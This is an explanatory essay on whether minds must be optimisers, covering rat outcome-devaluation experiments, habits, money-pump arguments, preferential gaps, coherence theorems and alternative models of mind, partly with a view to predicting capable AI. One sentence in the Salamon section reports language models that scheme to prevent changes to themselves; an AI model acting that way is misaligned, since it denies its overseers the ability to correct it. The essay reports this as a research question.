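Neither consistent choices nor a value signal would show that an animal acts in order to get something. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether rats do. They gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got for free. The researchers then took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the lever came back, the rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

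During the final test, pressing the lever produced no food, so the rats could not learn from the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that researchers leave out the reward so that any change in behaviour must come from what the animal already knows. The rats had learned separately that pressing produces pellets and that these pellets are bad, and they had to combine the two facts to press less.

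A habit wouldn't change in this way. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing, the illness won't affect the pressing, because the rat became ill away from the lever. A rat that had stored only a high value for pressing would also keep responding as before, until it pressed the lever and found the result was bad. This is therefore a test for a represented goal, an internal record of the outcome that the rat can re-evaluate separately from the action.

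A marble can't pass this test, because it has no separate record of the bottom of the bowl that we could make less attractive while the marble was somewhere else. Two rats can behave differently at the same lever because of what each learned elsewhere about the food, but two identical marbles released from the same point in the same bowl will roll the same way, whatever happened to them before.

Passing the test shows only that one of the rat's actions depends on how it currently regards one outcome, which doesn't require a utility function covering everything the rat might want. Dickinson also proposed requiring the animal to notice when a reward starts to depend on a different action. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn about causes in that way.

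### When does a goal become a habit?

In 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant to them. Rats that had earned 100 rewards in training pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. This suggests that the same action can begin as a way to get food and become a habit with more training.

Researchers have had difficulty producing this change in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, more practice made people say that their responses felt more automatic, but it didn't make them less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. This may be because human habits need weeks or months of repetition. The effect isn't fully reliable in animals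 either. In some studies, rats kept adjusting to changes in a reward's value even after long training.

A failed test can also be misinterpreted. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't make the reward unattractive enough. For example, a person who has eaten plenty of crisps but still wants another has a good reason to keep pressing the button.

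These experiments also suggest a way to test the phone-checking habit, which is to tell the owner, while the phone is in another room, that there is nothing new on it, and see whether they reach for it the next time they are bored. If they don't, they were probably checking it for what they expected to find. Removing everything interesting from the phone would be a less informative test, because if the owner stopped checking after a week, the habit might have faded because it no longer brought a reward.

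## Must a mind be an optimiser?

Perhaps a mind doesn't have to be an optimiser, or at least not all the time. Someone who reaches for their phone out of habit may not be trying to achieve anything, but they still have a mind. People argued about this in 2013 in the comments on the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*.

One participant thought that every mind is an optimiser, although some optimisers, such as evolution, are not minds. This participant used "optimiser" to mean something like a control loop, which takes in information, acts on it and so narrows the range of possible futures. It only has to find a somewhat better future, not the best one.

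An opponent replied that real minds do much that doesn't seem to optimise anything. On this view, intelligence is an adaptation that takes over when an animal's other adaptations aren't enough. For example, someone might hum and daydream on the way to work and start planning only when they find the road closed. The opponent also objected that if any standard of "better" will do, the claim that minds optimise is a tautology, because we can call whatever future a mind brings about the better one.

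We can avoid the tautology by fixing the standard in advance. It is harder to show that much of the mind optimises nothing. The defender wasn't sure which parts of the brain serve no optimising purpose, and even daydreaming might help people plan.

The essay itself describes harder cases, possible minds that never learn. Such a mind might expect each ball drawn from an urn to be red with probability 1/4, and still expect this after seeing three red balls in a row. If it learned nothing from any evidence, it could steer the future only by luck, so if it is a mind, a mind needn't be an optimiser. We could refuse to call it a mind, but a reader of the essay called a similar move a dodge.

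### Describing, working and becoming

The statement that minds are optimisers can mean at least three things:

- Description: we can describe any mind as maximising a utility function.
- Mechanism: minds work by maximising a utility function.
- Convergence: any sufficiently capable mind will come to act as if it maximised a utility function, whatever it was like to begin with.

The description claim is trivially true if we can choose a utility function to fit whatever behaviour we observe. Otherwise, the choice experiments count against it. The mechanism claim is about what happens inside a mind, and the evidence from monkeys' neurons is mixed. Neither the experiments nor the neural evidence settles the convergence claim, since people who choose inconsistently today might choose more consistently if they were wiser.

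The convergence claim matters most to researchers who want to predict what very capable AI would do. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) discusses it in the as-if form given here, because one can predict a system's behaviour without describing how it works inside.

### Paying to go in circles

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with the question of why expected utility should be the best way to make decisions in every circumstance. The usual answer is a coherence argument, which is meant to show that anyone who chooses differently is open to a needless loss. The simplest example is a money pump.

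Suppose a diner prefers curry to a sandwich, a sandwich to soup, and soup to curry, and will pay a penny to swap a dish for one they prefer. The diner starts with soup. A stallholder swaps the soup for a sandwich, the sandwich for curry, and the curry for soup, charging a penny each time. The diner now has soup again but is 3p poorer, and would lose £3 over a hundred rounds.

A diner who looks ahead can avoid this pump. Suppose the stallholder announces the three swaps in advance and will leave as soon as the diner refuses one. The diner knows that they would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with soup. They would rather have the sandwich, so they refuse the second swap and end up paying a penny for a lunch they like better than soup.

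A different series of offers catches even this diner. They now start with curry, and the stallholder announces:

1. You can pay a penny to keep the curry and end the dealing.
2. If you refuse, you can swap the curry for a sandwich and end the dealing.
3. If you refuse that too, you can swap the curry for soup or keep it for nothing.

The diner reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the soup because they prefer it to curry. Refusing the sandwich would therefore leave them with soup, so they would take the sandwich. This means that refusing to pay would leave them with a sandwich, and they would rather have curry and be a penny poorer. So they pay a penny for curry they could have kept for nothing, even though they knew every offer in advance.

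Gustafsson (*Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022) claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. If these arguments work and capable minds avoid sure losses, those minds should satisfy all three axioms. If they also satisfy continuity, they would choose as if maximising expected utility.

As Bales points out, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is a person who would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.01% chance. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

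It also isn't obvious that the diner with circular preferences should want to change them. They welcomed every swap, so from their point of view they paid 3p for three improvements. To break the cycle, they would have to give up one of their preferences, perhaps by coming to prefer curry to soup. They would then pay to replace soup with curry, which they currently consider the worse lunch. Bales makes the same point about an AI that has circular preferences and is designing its successor.

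### Options that nobody has ranked

The money pump for circular preferences doesn't need to assume completeness, because the diner already ranks every pair of meals. But avoiding cycles isn't enough to give someone a utility function. Wentworth's pizza eater has no circular preferences, but still lacks a utility function because they don't rank pepperoni against mushrooms.

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that defenders of the convergence claim often cite theorems that don't support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it does not involve avoidable losses. The complete class theorem does connect avoidable losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

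Thornley argues that a person's preferences can be incomplete even if they will choose something when they have to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap.

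People with gaps in their preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album for both, and then offers you the egg alone for the album. Your preferences don't rule out either swap, so you might accept both and lose the dollar. If you decided each swap by tossing a coin, you would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

But unlike the diner's preferences, yours don't force you into the loss. Thornley suggests avoiding it by never choosing anything you like less than something you have already turned down. You turned down the egg and the dollar together, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

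This policy never makes you act against your preferences, provided that you know the offers in advance and your strict preferences are transitive. It could do so only if the alternative to the forbidden option were even worse. Everything still on offer would then be worse than what you turned down earlier, so if you had looked ahead, you wouldn't have turned it down.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that money pumps don't establish those axioms either. Transitivity rules out cycles, but it also rules out, for example, preferring curry to a sandwich and a sandwich to soup while having a gap between curry and soup.

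One critic asked how following Thornley's policy differs from coming to prefer the album to the egg. The policy depends on your past, so if you had never turned down the egg plus the dollar, you could still choose either the egg or the album. We could represent the policy with a utility function over whole histories, but almost any behaviour fits some function of that kind.

Thornley's reply to the money pump argument for completeness seems successful, although Bales suspects that the argument does work for predicting what capable AI would do.

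### Gains for nothing

Some defenders of the convergence claim argue instead that a capable agent wouldn't pass up a sure gain. Suppose an agent refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have left it with one more mushroom. The agent hasn't lost anything, but it has done worse than it could have.

An agent that valued peppers at a fixed number of mushrooms would never make this mistake. It would accept the first trade if a pepper was worth more than one mushroom to it, and the second if a pepper was worth less than two. Any value meets at least one of these conditions.

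An agent with gaps could also avoid the mistake if it knew about both trades in advance, because together they give it a free mushroom. But offers often arrive without warning, and a fixed rate of exchange is an advantage when they do.

The same problem arises for a mind made up of subagents that can each veto a loss. Suppose two partners, Ann and Bill, will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Ann $1,000,000 and costs Bill $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any loss, they will refuse whichever offer they get. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each will gain $499,999.50 on average. Defenders argue that smart partners would make this agreement, so a group of capable agents wouldn't pass up sure gains for long.

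Wentworth answered that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading the body's energy just because a sure gain is available. Many systems miss chances to gain even though nobody can money-pump them. His opponent accepted this about existing systems, and claimed only that much more capable ones would be different. The argument from sure gains is therefore weak evidence about human minds as they are.

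### Is consistency worth the trouble?

Bales also questions whether capable minds would try to avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Presumably, either nobody uses those preferences to pump money from them or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

To money-pump someone, you need to know their preferences and have the goods they want. There are usually easier ways to take advantage of people. A fraudster can lie to them, and an employer with enough economic power can underpay them, even if their preferences are perfectly consistent.

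Consistency can also take a lot of computation. If you can buy any combination of 30 items, you have about a billion possible baskets to rank. Bales notes that calculating expected utilities becomes intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail, so a capable agent might do better to put its effort into something else, such as learning about financial markets. Greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because a creature that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Psychologists have reported that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

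Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation might push capable AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in common situations and where others are likely to take advantage of it. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it doesn't specify how closely the AI would resemble a maximiser.

### Consistent behaviour without goals

Even a perfectly consistent system might have no goals in the ordinary sense. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes a robot that constantly twitches. A utility function that rewards each twitch fits its behaviour, and nobody can exploit the robot, because it has nothing it cares about losing. The robot could even be intelligent, for example if it contained a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does.

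Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. The example shows only that we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence and consistency alone. We also need facts about how the mind came to exist, such as what its designers wanted. If a system contained an explicit utility function and maximised it, Shah would usually expect goal-directed behaviour, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. So we would learn more about a mind's goals from evidence for the mechanism claim than from evidence for the description claim.

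Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit, much as a fuel tax reduces driving without banning it. This is a good reason not to dismiss the arguments because of the twitching robot. But the arguments then describe a pressure on minds, and other pressures might be stronger.

### More than one way for a mind to grow up

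In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the researcher Anna Salamon doubts that all minds are developing towards the same form. Salamon uses "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, for something with a fixed utility function that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Theorems about such agents depend on idealisations, much as simple physics problems depend on frictionless planes. Salamon suggests that other idealisations could lead to other forms of mind, each of which might be stable for a time.

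People in the past often followed customs, friends or social roles even when this worked against their stated desires. If people now act more like utility maximisers, this may be because smart minds converge on this behaviour, or because people learned the theory and imitated it. Salamon asks the same question about language models that scheme to prevent changes to themselves, since they may be imitating what people have written about AI.

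One possible alternative is a mind that works like an economy. Suppose two farmers have 50 coins each, and one cares only about what happens if there is a flood. If a flood is possible, this farmer spends 40 coins preparing for it. If the flood doesn't come, the farmer has 10 coins left and far less influence than the other. The possibility of a flood has changed what the economy does even when no flood comes, which violates the independence axiom. Yet economies can grow more powerful over time.

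Salamon admits to having no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invaders. Likewise, nobody has explained how a utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its machinery.

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the debate becomes clearer if we ask how much a mind cares about the future. He thinks a smart mind has to care about it to some extent, because a mind without even implied preferences about the future would just writhe around and look mechanical. But a smart mind could also care about other things, such as keeping promises or being a certain kind of person.

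Byrnes considers the hypothesis that as a mind grew smarter, even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually displace all its other concerns. He hasn't seen a good argument for it. A mind that cares about honesty has a reason not to make itself stop caring about it, because the change would be bad by its present standards.

Another participant defended the standard view by saying that no sensible person would pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then for another straight back, unless they really liked taxis. The exception is important because a money pump is an objection only to someone who cares about where the trades leave them. A person who cares about the journey can reasonably pay to go in a circle.

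Byrnes accepts that agents who care only about the distant future will, other things being equal, have the most influence on it. Salamon wasn't sure that even these agents would win. For example, a mind that wanted only to develop one branch of mathematics might create researchers who loved mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision, but those researchers would have goals of their own.

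The most useful suggestion in the discussion was to treat money pumps as one of several pressures that shape a mind. Others include limits on computing power and the benefits of being easy to cooperate with. A person who never breaks a promise will sometimes lose out, but more people may be willing to make deals with them.

### A model that is hard to see past

Flint, who defined optimising systems by their target sets and basins, also warns against relying on the agent model alone. In this model, an unchanging algorithm receives observations from its environment and sends back actions. The model leaves out the physical details of the senses, the muscles and whatever runs the algorithm.

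Flint thinks the agent model of minds is a good one, but that its success can make people forget it is a model. An engineer who has had much success treating a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump might likewise forget that the two are different. Anyone who uses only one model will find it hard to tell which features belong to the world and which to the model. Flint also fears that people who believe they are agents deep down will build AI systems that really are agents. The model would then describe those machines accurately, even though it is only a rough description of people.

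An essay published online in 2026 goes further and argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of our interests. On this view, calling something an agent summarises many facts about how it makes decisions. The summary works well for people dealing with one another but may mislead us about AI. In a reply to a reader, the author compared this to Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is just a set of other facts about a person.

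Readers raised two good objections to the essay. The first is that if a natural kind is any category scientists find useful, agency may qualify as much as many biological categories do. The second is that the essay's criticism of utility maximisation is really about rationality rather than agency, because many theories of agency don't include utility. The author accepted much of this and added that "natural kind" might not be a natural kind either.

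The essay is more convincing when it criticises the habit of treating actual minds as imperfect copies of an ideal. If a person does not maximise utility, we can call this a defect or conclude that their mind works in another way.

### Four other ways to run a mind

Flint asked for a second model to set beside the agent model but didn't propose one. There are several candidates.

| Model | What selects an action | A sign that a mind works this way |
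|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A comparison of the options' expected utilities | Choices respond to any relevant change in odds or stakes |
| Satisficing | A standard that an option has to meet | The search stops there, even if continuing would be cheap |
| Feedback control | The gap between a reading and a set level | It corrects errors after they appear |
| Evolved habits | A cue | The behaviour continues when it no longer does any good |
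| Sensorimotor | A web of habits, shaped by the current goal | Practice and posture affect what it does |

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and each flat they view is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. If they take the first one that scores at least 80, they will view five flats on average, and the one they take will score 90 on average.

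An optimiser might do exactly the same. If the best flat so far scores r, one more viewing raises the best score by an average of

$$\frac{(100-r)^2}{200}$$

If the burden of each viewing is equivalent to 2 points, an optimiser should continue only while the expected gain from another viewing is more than 2, which is until r reaches 80. We could distinguish the optimiser from someone with a fixed standard of 80 by reducing the burden to 0.5 points. The optimiser would then hold out for 90, while the person with the fixed standard would still accept 80. A commenter on Salamon's essay thought that people and animals often stop in this way, by treating a very likely success as certain.

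Feedback control doesn't involve comparing options. Suppose a cyclist aims for 20 km/h and adds 20 watts of effort for every km/h below that. On a hill where holding 17 km/h takes 60 extra watts, they will settle at 17 km/h. They are following a rule that usually keeps them near their target speed, without weighing speed against tiredness. They aren't maximising a utility function that depends only on closeness to 20 km/h, because they could get closer by pedalling harder. The participant in the 2013 exchange who defined optimisers as control loops would count such a system as an optimiser, but Salamon's stricter definition would exclude it.

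An animal can also behave well by carrying out evolved habits. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest stretches out its neck and rolls the egg back with its bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose often completes the movement anyway. Natural selection favoured the movement because it saved eggs, but the goose can perform the movement without representing that result.

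People have more flexible habits, but one reader of the 2026 essay argued that they too are loose bundles of evolved and learned rules. The reader thought a utility function that fitted a person's behaviour would be at least as complex as the human genome, which holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, and would still fail where the person's preferences were missing or inconsistent.

Barandiaran and Rama give habits a larger role. They say a single self-strengthening habit is more like a parasite than a person, who is a whole web of habits that depend on one another. A goal organises part of this web for a time, and reaching the goal changes the web. They compare this to a ball that rolls on an elastic blanket and changes the slopes as it moves.

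Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. The guest looks in the fridge and the pantry, then tries a shop and a café. After finding the drink, the guest starts looking for the glass. A utility function could rank the possible results of the evening, but Barandiaran and Rama want to explain how the guest moves from one activity to the next.

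They also require success and failure to affect what happens next. Someone who fails should try again, change their method, or give up in a way that affects what they do afterwards. A person who compulsively checks a locked door meets none of these conditions, so the checking isn't directed at a goal.

Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A.

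Barandiaran and Rama explain this mistake as a conflict between the practised movement towards A and the memory of the toy at B. If we instead explain it by beliefs and desires, we might say the baby wants the toy and wrongly believes it is at A. But babies do much better if they search standing up instead of sitting, and we wouldn't expect a change of posture to correct a belief. They also don't reliably make the mistake when they only have to look.

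A defender of the belief-and-desire model could say that the baby knows where the toy is but its arm goes the wrong way, as a chess player's hand might slip. But more practice at A makes the mistake more common, so the practised movement seems to be part of how the baby chooses where to reach. The sensorimotor account explains this better, though it is much less precise than expected utility theory. Barandiaran and Rama leave the mathematics of goals for later work, so we can't yet use their account to predict, for example, the odds at which someone would give up a sandwich for a chance of curry.
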